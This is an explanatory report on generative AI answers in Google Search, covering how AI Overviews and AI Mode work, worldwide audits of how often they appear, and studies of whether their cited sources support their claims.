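# Generative AI in search engines: effects on users and how to assess them

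## How generated answers became part of search

Search engines with generative AI use language models to write answers on the results page, the page returned for a query. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it can write fluent prose on almost any subject. For about twenty-five years, the results page consisted mostly of links to other people's websites, with advertisements around them. From 2014, Google also put a short extract from one website above the links, in the website's own words. A generated answer is new text that a model writes in reply to the query, usually from several pages, and no editor reads it before the user does.

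Google handles around nine in ten of the world's searches, and most research on generated answers in search concerns two of its products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. An AI Overview is a generated answer, with links to sources, on Google's ordinary results page. AI Mode is a conversational search interface that replies in prose and takes follow-up questions. Researchers gathered most of their evidence before Google joined the two in May 2026, so a study's date affects how far its findings apply to the page people see now.

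### From query to answer

Suppose someone types "can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril". Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and, in some patients, strain the kidneys, so a good answer has to include these caveats.

The engine first decides whether to generate an answer. Google publishes no full rule for this, but says that AI Overviews appear where its systems judge that they add something to the ordinary results. A question in plain words gives a model much more to write about than a search for a bank's login page. Cost probably plays a part too, since a generated answer takes more computing than a list of links. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch, which would weaken one reason for holding answers back. The trigger rate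 is the share of queries in a given sample for which a generated answer appears, and it varies a great deal with the sample. The engine rarely has to make this decision in AI Mode, because that interface is designed to reply in prose.

The next step is retrieval, in which the engine searches its index, a stored and sorted copy of much of the web, for pages relevant to the query. In AI Mode, a model first splits the question into several narrower searches and runs them at the same time, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". For the ibuprofen question, these searches might cover how the two drugs interact, how painkillers affect kidney function, and which painkillers people with high blood pressure can take. According to Google's guidance for website owners, AI Overviews may also use the technique. The answer can therefore draw on pages that would not have ranked near the top for the words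 the user typed, so someone who scrolls down to check it against the ordinary links may be looking at different pages.

The system then places passages from the retrieved pages in the model's input, together with the question and some instructions, and the model writes its reply a word or so at a time. To add links, a system can have the model name its sources as it writes, or it can match finished sentences to pages afterwards. Google does not document its own method in detail. With either method, a link beside a sentence means the system has associated a page with that sentence. The page may not support the sentence, and a reader has to open it to check.

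Finally, the search engine displays the generated answer. An AI Overview usually appears at the top of the page, partly collapsed, with a "Show more" button. On a phone, it can push the first ordinary link off the screen. In AI Mode, the answer takes up most of the page, with links in or beside it.

Two people who type the same query can get different answers, depending on their location, the date, the pages in the index and, increasingly, their account. According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), users in nearly 200 countries and territories can let AI Mode draw on their own Gmail and Google Photos. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, and that consumers get it in AI Mode only on the two more expensive paid plans. A researcher who wants to know what someone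 saw therefore has to record it at the time, because running the query again later from another place may not reproduce it.

### Why retrieval reduces invented claims without removing them

A language model with no access to documents writes from what it learned in training. Given a question *q*, it draws each next word *w*ₜ from a probability distribution *p*(*w*ₜ | *q*, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁), which depends only on the question and the words already produced, not on any source. When the training text contained little about a subject, the most probable next word can be fluent but wrong, so the model can produce a made-up dosage or court case.

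Retrieval adds the passages *d*₁ … *d*ₖ to the model's input, so the model draws each word from *p*(*w*ₜ | *q*, *d*₁ … *d*ₖ, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁). If one passage states the warning about kidneys plainly, words that repeat the warning become much more probable. Retrieval also lets the system use facts that are newer than the model's training. Both are large gains, but the passages only shift the probabilities, so the model can still write things that the passages do not contain. No step described so far checks whether the finished text is true.

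Generated answers can be wrong for several reasons. The retrieved page may be wrong or a joke. In May 2024, an AI Overview relied on such a page when it suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. The page may also be accurate but about something else, such as a drug with a similar name. The model may combine two accurate passages into a claim that neither supports, leave out an exception, or fill a gap between passages with information from its training. Splitting a question into several searches brings in more material, which helps with complicated questions but also gives the model more passages to combine incorrectly.

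Claim fidelity is whether the pages a generated answer cites support what it says, which is different from whether the answer is true. Suppose a health forum wrongly states that ibuprofen never affects blood pressure drugs. An answer that repeats this and links to the forum is faithful but false. If the answer instead gives the correct warning but links to a page about paracetamol, it is true but unfaithful. A user who clicks through would notice that the paracetamol page doesn't support the warning, but might come away from the forum more convinced of the false claim. An audit that scores only fidelity or only truth will miss errors in the other.

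### From Bing's chat to a single search box

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chat feature to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. People joined a waiting list and then chose to open the chat. Google began testing generated answers that May, also with people who had signed up.

The larger change came on May 14, 2024, when Google released AI Overviews to ordinary users in the United States. Users didn't have to sign up, and Google offered no setting to turn the feature off permanently. Google extended it to Britain, India, Japan and a few other countries in August, to more than a hundred countries by the end of October, and to Germany, Italy, Spain and others in March 2025. Google opened AI Mode to a group of paying subscribers in March 2025 and to all users in the United States that May. Pichai dates its global expansion to October 2025.

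Other engines have comparable features. Bing now has Copilot Search, which writes a summary with links. DuckDuckGo, a smaller engine that markets itself on privacy, has Search Assist, which shows short generated answers. Users can choose how often these answers appear, or turn them off.

Until the spring of 2026, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode were largely separate. AI Overviews appeared on the results page, and users opened AI Mode through a tab or a button. On May 19, 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Google announced a redesign that connects the two. The search box now expands as the user types and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as text. The technology site 9to5Google described shortcuts to AI Mode below the box and typing suggestions meant to anticipate what the user is looking for, not only complete the phrase. Tapping "Show more"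 on the results page leads from the AI Overview into AI Mode. Google describes the intended path as a question, then a results page with an AI Overview, then a follow-up in AI Mode.

Liz Reid, who runs Search at Google, said at a briefing that the aim was for most users to reach the right place without having to make a choice. TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years* quotes her as saying "they don't have to think about where to go." Users can still get only traditional results by selecting the "Web" tab, according to techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026), but they have to know the tab is there.

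The redesign affects how well studies from 2024 or 2025 apply to the present. For someone who wanted more after reading an AI Overview, the nearest next step used to be a link, but now it is often another question to the same system. A drop in visits to outside websites seems a reasonable guess, though Google says its AI features send websites billions of clicks a week. Google also planned for Search, in the summer of 2026, to build layouts and interactive graphics for individual questions, and to offer subscribers "information agents" that watch a topic in the background and send updates. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Pichai told investors in October 2026 that Google was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into one experience.

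### The number of users, and how few of them asked

Citing Google's own figures, Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users, up from the 2 billion Google reported in July 2025. He said AI Mode had more than 1 billion after its first year, and he again reported more than 1 billion in July 2026. According to Kanchwala's account of the third-quarter earnings call in October 2026, the number of queries was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years, queries in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional ones, and one in five AI Mode searches involved voice, images or documents.

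The 2.5 billion figure is good evidence of how many people AI Overviews reach, but very weak evidence of how many use them. Pichai did not define an active user of AI Overviews. For an app, the term normally means someone who opened it at least once in the month. AI Overviews appear on the results page without being requested, so an active user may be anyone who was shown one once. The figure could therefore include people who scrolled past a single AI Overview in May as well as people who read ten a day.

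People who use Google's Gemini app open a product that they know is an AI system. The app passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo. Most people who see an AI Overview, by contrast, typed a query into the search box they had used for years and got a results page that had changed. The title of Chow's (2026) *Time* article, *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, describes this shift.

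People who open a chatbot have at least some cue that a machine wrote the reply, but people on a results page see a small label and a paragraph where Google used to quote a website. They may take the paragraph for a quotation, or for Google's considered view. Surveys that ask people whether they use AI will miss many who use it only through search. It is also hard to compare users with non-users. Chatbot users chose the product, so they differ from non-users in ways that can distort the comparison, while so many people receive generated answers in search that few remain to compare them with.

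### From exposure to outcome

A generated answer can change someone's life only through a series of steps, and studies differ mainly in which step they observe. The table shows these steps for the ibuprofen query.

| Step | What it covers | In the ibuprofen example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What a person is actually shown: whether a generated answer appears, what it says and which sources it names | An AI Overview appears and leaves out the warning about kidneys |
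| Attention and clicks | Whether the person reads it, and whether they go on to an outside website | They read two lines and close the page |
| Belief | What they now think, and how sure they are | They think the combination is safe for everyone |
| Decision | What they do | They take ibuprofen daily for a bad back |
| Outcome in life | What happens to their health, money, vote or time | Their blood pressure rises, or nothing happens |
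| Later effects on the supply of information | What websites go on to publish | A health site loses visits and stops updating its drug pages |

Two terms describe the second step. An organic click is a click from the results page to an outside website that did not pay for its place. A zero-click search is a search without an organic click. The person in the example made a zero-click search, but so would someone who read a complete and accurate warning and decided not to take the ibuprofen. Generated answers can help or harm users through the same steps, and counting clicks does not show which happened.

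People drop out at each step between seeing a misleading answer and being harmed by it, so the number harmed is hard to estimate from the number exposed. In an invented example, a million people see a misleading answer. Of these, 40% read it, 20% of the readers come to believe something false because of it, 10% of the believers act on it, and 1% of those who act come to harm. That makes 1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 80 people. Even a tiny rate of harm can mean real cases when the audience is this large. But if each of the four rates might be half or double the value assumed, the total could be anywhere from 5 to 1,280. Measuring exposure precisely would not narrow that range. That would take evidence about the steps in between, such as what people believe and do after reading the answer, which a search engine's logs do not record.

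The last step in the table affects the first. Many websites depend on advertising, subscriptions, or volunteers who first came as readers. If generated answers reduce visits, some sites may publish less, which would leave less material for search engines to retrieve. This could take years to appear, and it would also affect people who never read generated answers.

### Comparing with a world without the answer

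Claiming that a generated answer caused something means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what the same users would have seen and done without the answer. The person who closed the page after two lines visited no health site. The AI Overview may have kept them from visiting one, or they might have left just as quickly after reading the extract above the links on the older kind of page. If *Y*(1) is the number of sites they visit with the answer on the page and *Y*(0) is the number without it, the effect on them is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both terms for one person and one search.

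Comparing searches that produced a generated answer with searches that did not is an unreliable way to measure the answers' effect, because the search engine determines which searches get them. For example, before any generated answers exist, people might click a link in 70% of searches for a particular website and 40% of searches that ask a question. If the engine then adds answers only to the questions, the comparison will show a gap of 30 percentage points even if the answers change nobody's behaviour.

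Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a search engine tosses a coin for each of 2,000 accounts, and shows about half of them results pages with generated answers and the other half the same pages without. The assignment doesn't depend on age, illness, curiosity or what people search for, so the two groups will differ in these only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. If the groups' average clicks then differ by more than chance would explain, the answers caused the difference. Companies routinely test new features this way. When a company keeps a random group without a feature after others have received it, the test is called a holdback experiment, and it can detect effects that take months to develop. Even a long holdback experiment can't detect effects that reach both groups equally. For example, if a health site closes for lack of visitors, it closes for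 both groups, so comparing them will show no difference.

When nobody has randomly assigned users, researchers can use a quasi-experiment, a comparison that relies on an uneven rollout or similar event instead. For example, AI Overviews reached the United States ten months before Germany. Suppose that over those months clicks per 100 searches fell from 60 to 50 in the United States and from 58 to 55 in Germany (the numbers are again invented). The German fall of 3 is an estimate of what would have happened in the United States anyway, so the estimated effect is the remaining fall of 7. This assumes that clicks would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. An American election or a new chatbot popular with Americans could make that assumption false, so a careful study checks whether clicks in the two countries followed parallel trends in the years before.

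In May 2026, Google launched a redesign that combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, releasing it worldwide on desktop and mobile on the day it was announced. Its effects are much harder to study because no countries received it months later that researchers could use as a comparison.

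## A worldwide audit of how often generated answers appear

Google does not publish the share of searches that produce an AI Overview, so outside researchers run searches themselves and count how many do. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same set of about 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, by then from 243 countries and territories, and collected 2.8 million sets of results. Their figures describe AI Overviews before the redesign of May 2026.

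### The same queries a year apart

People may see more generated answers because Google shows them for more queries, or because people change what they type, for instance by asking full questions once they notice that questions get answers. Repeating identical queries rules out the second cause, so any increase has to come from Google's side. It could come from deliberate policy, but a better model or a larger index could also raise the share of queries that get a generated answer, without anyone at Google making a decision about a particular subject.

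The team sent its queries through SerpApi, a commercial service that returns Google's results pages as data, and set each search's location to the country being studied. In the United States, AI Overviews appeared for 42% of the queries in October and November 2024 and for 67% of the same queries in August and September 2025, a relative rise of 60%. The relative rise was 44% in Britain, 54% in India, and between 73% and 82% in Mexico, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil.

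Aral and colleagues also report that exposure spread from 7 countries to 229. The first figure is 7 because in 2024 they queried only the seven countries where Google had already launched the feature. That list went out of date before they had finished collecting data. On October 28, Google announced an expansion to more than a hundred countries (Venkatachary, 2024, *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*). Canada was among them, and according to Google's *AI Overviews in Search are coming to Canada* (2024), it had already been testing the feature on a small share of Canadian searches. Exposure did spread, but much of that spread had happened by the end of 2024.

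Most of the 229 countries had trigger rates between 55% and 70% in the autumn of 2025. The rate was 7.4% in Iceland, where nearly everyone is online, and 8.3% in Somalia. The team used only English queries, so the rates don't cover searches in Icelandic or Somali.

France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no AI Overviews, which Aral and colleagues call surprising. China blocks Google Search, which explains the absence there. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive quoted by the technology site Thurrott, had blamed "regulatory uncertainty" for the absence in France. Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026) dates the start of the French rollout to July 22, 2026. Less than a month later, Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews just launched in France*, reported AI Overviews for 52.63% of 100,000 French search terms. Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells software to search marketers and chose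 the terms itself. Still, exposure in a country can evidently go from none to high within weeks.

Phrasing made a large difference everywhere. Across all the countries in 2025, questions produced an AI Overview 60% of the time, statements 37%, and navigational queries (searches for a particular website) 12%. In the seven countries with data from both years, the rate for questions rose by half, to 74%. The rate for navigational queries more than quadrupled, but only to 15%.

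The frequency of AI Overviews also varied by topic. Worldwide in 2025, they appeared for 65% of general knowledge queries, 58% of health queries and 13% of shopping queries. In the original seven countries, the rate for health queries was already 51% in 2024, and it rose by 42%, which puts it at about 72%. So Google was not withholding generated answers from medical questions in general, even in the first months after launch.

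### What happened to Covid queries

Covid queries were the exception, with AI Overviews appearing for 1% of them in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues attribute this to American politics. Google almost never generated answers about Covid while the White House, under President Biden, was pressing online platforms to limit misinformation on the subject. They write that the generated answers followed "almost overnight" after Donald Trump signed an executive order against such pressure in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

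Aral and colleagues can't date the change that closely because they collected no data between November 8, 2024 and August 28, 2025. The jump could have come in December, before the order, or in mid-August. The order also binds federal agencies and doesn't tell search engines what to answer, though Google might have read it as a signal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and left the legality of the earlier policy undecided. Aral and colleagues incorrectly say that the court largely upheld the president's right to set that policy.

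The general expansion is too small to explain the jump for Covid. A rise of 42%, like the one for other health queries, would have taken the share of Covid queries with generated answers from 1% to less than 2%. Instead, the 2025 rate for Covid is close to the rate for health as a whole, which is what one would expect if Google had kept a special block on Covid and then lifted it.

Google had ordinary reasons to lift any restriction on AI Overviews for Covid searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it withholds AI Overviews on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics" and requires high confidence in the quality of an answer. By 2025 medical advice on Covid was changing slowly, so Google may have stopped treating the subject as rapidly evolving. A newer model may also have passed a quality test that an older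 one failed. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The timing also weakens the first, because the World Health Organization had declared the emergency over in May 2023, more than a year before Aral and colleagues measured a rate of 1%.

Weekly measurements would have made it much easier to tell a political cause from the release of a new model. If politics was the cause, the rate should have jumped soon after January 20, 2025, probably along with the rates for vaccines, elections and other subjects on which the White House had pressed platforms. A new model would more likely have raised rates across medicine on the day of its release. The data support the conclusion that a block was lifted, but the political explanation is a conjecture.

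The Covid sample was also small, at 74 of 11,372 queries. Chance can't turn 1% into 66% even in a sample of that size, but 74 queries are a weak basis for estimating a worldwide rate. Without links to sources, readers have nothing to check an answer against. AI Overviews displayed such links 92% of the time on other subjects but only 50% of the time on Covid, and none of these explanations easily accounts for the difference.

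### Why published trigger rates conflict

In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 of Google's trending queries from the United States and found AI Overviews for 13.7% of them. During the same weeks, Peec AI, a company that sells data on how brands appear in AI answers, ran 500,000 prompts in many countries and reported a rate of 91.4% for the United States. Peec AI has a commercial interest in a high number, but both figures may well be accurate.

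Other researchers started from people's actual searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the searches of a paid panel of Americans who used Chrome on desktop computers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers a month of searches by 900 American adults. Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran several very different collections of queries in December 2025. The table gives the resulting rates, all for the United States.

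| Searches | When | Share with an AI Overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research collections, two-thirds questions | October–November 2024 | 42% | Aral and colleagues |
| The same queries again | August–September 2025 | 67% | Aral and colleagues |
| Searches by a panel of adults | March 2025 | 18% | Pew Research Center |
| A research collection of real searches | December 2025 | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
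| Trending searches | December 2025 | 8.1% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Searches by a desktop panel | January–February 2026 | About 42% | Agarwal and Sen |
| Trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Prompts chosen by a vendor | April 2026 | 91.4% | Peec AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from the share of questions in each sample. If *s* is the share of queries that are questions, *a* the trigger rate for questions and *b* the rate for everything else, then the overall rate is

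*r* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

In the trending sample of Xu and colleagues, 4,198 of the 55,393 queries (7.6%) were questions. Questions produced an AI Overview 64.7% of the time and other queries 9.5% of the time, so the overall rate was 0.076 × 64.7% + 0.924 × 9.5% = 13.7%. If half the queries had been questions and Google had treated each kind the same way, the overall rate would have been 0.5 × 64.7% + 0.5 × 9.5%, or about 37%. The rate would have nearly tripled solely because the mix of queries was different.

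In the worldwide audit, 7,560 of the 11,372 queries were questions, about 66%. Nearly nine in ten came from three public collections that consist largely of questions, one of which holds questions posted on Quora rather than searches. If the trending sample had contained the same share of questions, its rates would give 46%, compared with the audit's American rate of 67%. By this estimate, the share of questions explains about 32 of the 53 percentage points between the trending sample's 13.7% and the audit's 67%, and the other 21 must have another explanation.

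Much of that difference is probably due to how new the subjects are. The audit's queries come from collections that are mostly years old, on subjects many websites have had time to cover, while trending searches concern very recent events. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and for 12.7% of those trending longer, which fits Google's stated caution about rapidly evolving topics. Sport also made up just over half of Xu and colleagues' sample and had a trigger rate of 9.8%. Without sport, their overall rate rises to about 18%.

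Questions in these samples trigger generated answers more often than other queries largely because the people asking them want different things, and only partly because of the question form itself. Grossman and colleagues reduced 1,000 questions to keywords, turning "when was the first cell phone call made" into "first cell phone call", for example. The trigger rate fell modestly, from 86.2% to 76.5%. The gap was much larger between shopping searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy", at 17.4%, and questions about which product to choose, at 92%. A person who types a product name may want a shop, while one who asks which lamp suits a small room wants advice.

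Of these figures, Agarwal and Sen's 42% is the closest to what Americans were shown in early 2026, because it comes from searches people made for their own purposes. Agarwal and Sen attribute the gap between their rate and the audit's 67% to the audit's curated queries. PPC Land reported that a June 2026 revision changed the rate to 41% of 68,089 searches. However, the panel was not a random sample of the population, and it left out phones.

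Compared with Pew's 18%, this figure suggests that exposure in real searches more than doubled in under a year. The audit also found an increase. The size of the increase is less certain, because Pew used a panel recruited to represent American adults, while Agarwal and Sen recruited from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and required a minimum of recent browsing. Pew also reran its panel's searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview, so some of its results may differ from what people saw in March.

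### Politics and health

Trigger rates by topic depend just as much on the sample. Among Xu and colleagues' trending queries, AI Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries and 26.6% of health queries. Rates across all topics ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Xu and colleagues interpret the low rate for politics as a sign that Google makes undisclosed editorial choices.

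Other samples cast doubt on whether this holds generally. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for, and 93.8% of these questions produced an AI Overview. The ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reports that a study by the doctoral student Shir Weinbrand found a rate of nearly half for political and news searches. Google may well restrict generated answers on breaking political news, but it clearly does show them for questions about politicians.

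The 26.6% rate for health comes from only 278 trending queries, and the audit's rate was more than twice as high. A trending health query may be the name of an outbreak or a celebrity's illness, while people worried about their own health often ask specific questions that stay relevant, such as the one about ibuprofen and lisinopril. Of the 35 trending queries on any subject that began with "can", 34 produced an AI Overview. The health rate from trending searches is therefore weak evidence of how often a patient who asks about medicines gets a generated answer.

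### What a useful exposure figure needs

An estimate of exposure for a whole population has to start from real searches and count people as well as searches. Suppose one person makes 90 searches and sees 9 AI Overviews, and another makes 10 searches and sees 6. The trigger rate over all 100 searches is 15%, but the average of the two people's own rates (10% and 60%) is 35%. In the Pew data, 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, but 58% of people made at least one such search during the month. Someone who searches rarely, and mostly when worried, could see generated answers in a large share of the searches that matter to them.

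The weights should also reflect where people live and which device they use. In Britain, 70% to 80% of Google searches come from mobile devices. Grossman and colleagues found nearly the same trigger rate on phones and desktop computers for the same queries, so a study of desktop users could still be roughly right about that rate, unless people search for different things on their phones. However, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that an AI Overview highlights up to three sources on a desktop screen but may display none on a phone until the user taps "Show more".

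The audit should report separate figures for health and voting searches, because a national average doesn't show how often generated answers appear for either topic. Each figure needs a large enough sample, but a sample in proportion to real searching would contain mostly entertainment, shopping and the names of websites. Researchers can collect extra health searches, report their rate, and then weight them by their real share of searches when calculating the average for the population.

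Children, older people and people who are ill also need separate figures, but automated searches aren't tied to a user's age or health. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands AI Overviews To More EU Regions*, Google at first limited AI Overviews in nine European countries to signed-in users aged 18 and over, so two members of one household could get different pages. The May 2026 redesign made it easy to continue from an AI Overview into AI Mode, so a trigger rate also misses whatever a teenager reads in the conversation after the first answer.

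Finally, an answer on the screen may go unread. In the revised figures from Agarwal and Sen, more than 87% of AI Overviews stood at the very top of the page, so roughly 36% of all searches returned a page that began with one. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that 60% of American adults said they ever read such summaries. The share was 72% among people under 30 and 38% among those 65 and over. Counting older people as exposed whenever an AI Overview appears could therefore overstate how many of them read it. But people may not recognise AI summaries when they read them. In an earlier Pew survey, from August 2025, 13% weren't sure how often they saw them. Recordings of scrolling and time on the page, made with the user's consent, would be better evidence than memory.

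Google could supply most of the counts itself. Aral and colleagues want search companies to publish trigger rates every quarter, by country and topic. Google has already given Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) part of this data, the share of British queries that displayed an AI Overview. The CMA's *Appendix B* charts that share from June 2024 to July 2025, but the percentages are left blank in the published text. Other figures in the appendix give a rough lower limit. ChatGPT received between 10% and 20% as many British queries as Google Search in June 2025, and AI Overviews appeared for more queries than ChatGPT received, so their trigger rate in Britain must have been above 10%.

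## A forty-day audit of what the answers say and cite

Trigger rates measure how often people get a generated answer, but not whether its sources support it. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews from trending queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026, split them into separate claims, and compared 98,020 of those claims with the pages Google cited. They finished a month before Google's redesign, so their results describe the older AI Overviews.

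### How the team checked a claim

Every day, the team downloaded the queries Google listed as trending in the United States, in 19 categories. An automated Chrome browser in Northern Virginia typed each query into Google, clicked "Show more" and saved the whole answer with its links. It began every search with no cookies or history, so the results show what Google gives an unknown user in one American location. Grossman and colleagues found some support for this approach when they compared automated searches for 100 queries with searches from one author's signed-in browser. The sources differed about as much as they did between two automated runs.

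The team's software then downloaded the cited pages, except those on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and other social platforms, which often require a login or block automated access. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each answer into short factual claims that make sense on their own. For example, it split an AI Overview about the 2026 NFL Draft into 13 claims, including that the draft is a three-day event. Using the text of the pages the answer cited, the model then gave each claim one of five labels.

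| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support the claim only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |
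| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page described a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1.4% |

Xu and colleagues count both clear and vague claims as supported, so 89.0% of claims count as supported. The other 11.0% are unsupported, a category that here also includes contradicted claims and claims on which the sources conflict.

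Two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, checked the model's work by hand. In 100 answers, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims broke the rules for a good claim, but the model missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the NFL example, the answer named ESPN as a broadcaster, but no extracted claim covers this. The instructions also excluded advice to the reader, so if an AI Overview told someone to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, nobody would have checked that sentence against the sources.

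The students also reviewed 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In both disagreements the model had overstated the support, once for a clear claim and once for a vague one. If one in 20 claims labeled as supported were mislabeled, the errors would affect about 4.5% of all claims. Some of those claims might still be partly supported, but if none were, the unsupported rate would be about 15.5%. Forty labels are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

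Leaving out social media biases the result in the opposite direction. If an AI Overview took a fact from a YouTube video, the model wasn't given the video and would label the claim omitted. Nearly 60% of the omitted and incorrect claims came from answers that cited at least one social platform. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the social pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. But the incorrect claims would still count as unsupported under the audit's rules, because another cited page contradicts them. Reclassifying only the omitted claims gives about 6.7%. Even that is probably too low, because *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that generative search systems made comparatively little use of the social media pages they cited.

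The software also marked some weather claims as unsupported when Google had probably reported the forecast correctly, because forecast pages had often changed by the time the software read them. As a result, only 48.2% of claims in the climate category counted as supported. This category has little effect on the overall rate because it contains just 128 of the 7,583 answers.

### From claims to whole answers

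The average answer contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 78% of answers of that length would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78).

Of the 7,491 answers that the team could check, 3,141 had no unsupported claims. The other 58.1% had at least one, compared with the 78% expected if errors were independent. These answers had 2.5 unsupported claims on average, more than the 1.8 or so that independent errors would produce, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers. In 64 answers, every claim was unsupported. Differences in length also explain part of the gap between 78% and 58.1%, because an answer with three claims has far fewer chances to include an unsupported one than an answer with thirty.

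A person who reads one of these AI Overviews in full is therefore more likely than not to find a claim that the cited pages don't support, though often only one among a dozen. The true share could be even higher because of the facts the model missed.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

No cited page mentioned AXS, but AXS belongs to AEG, the parent company of Coachella's organiser, so the claim about tickets may well be true. Other claims are false despite having a source. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" before the two boxers had fought, and an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of its sources supported this, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Xu and colleagues' method skips Facebook, so it would have marked the claim as unsupported, but it could have marked it as supported if the same joke had appeared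 on an ordinary website.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, measured correctness and support separately in a test for the *New York Times*. It searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Of 1,609 AI Overviews from early 2026, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% gave the correct answer but included at least one unsupported claim. Oumi checked only whether the answer to the question was true, so the other claims may be true or false.

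Answers can become more accurate while fewer of them are fully supported. Oumi compared answers to 158 questions before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 as the underlying model. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, and the gain in correctness is about eight questions.

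Oumi found support for only 67% of individual claims, partly because it compared them with the short passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. A *New York Times* article about Oumi's test, reprinted by the Miami Herald, estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate applies an error rate for difficult trivia to all Google searches. According to Webb, a Google spokesperson objected that the questions don't represent real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong.

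The results differ far more for health questions. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the highest rate of any category, but they had only 74 health answers. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google in September 2026, after the redesign, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

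Several differences between the two studies help explain the gap. Half of the HealthBench questions have 31 words or more, while most trending queries have three or fewer. Agnoli and colleagues checked a statement against the pages Google had attached to it, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the answer cited. Agnoli and colleagues also included advice, such as one AI Overview's instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. Running both methods on the same answers would show how much each difference matters. For now, the 94.8% is weak evidence of what happens when a patient describes a complicated problem.

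Agnoli and colleagues also had a model score the answers against criteria that doctors wrote for each question. The answers earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and lost most of the rest by omitting information. In 2,065 cases, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and the answers made such a claim in 22.2% of those cases.

An answer's score for accuracy and completeness was almost uncorrelated with the share of its statements that had support (0.01, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). One possible reason is that the model writes mainly from its training and the system finds links afterwards. But the two measures also cover different things, because answers lost points mostly for what they left out, while support concerns only what they included. The correlation therefore doesn't show that supported and unsupported claims are equally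 likely to be true. Doctors would have to check a random sample of both to find out.

### Whether AI Overviews cite better sources

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cited sources had an average credibility of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for links on the first page. Much of this conflict seems to come from what each team counted as the first page.

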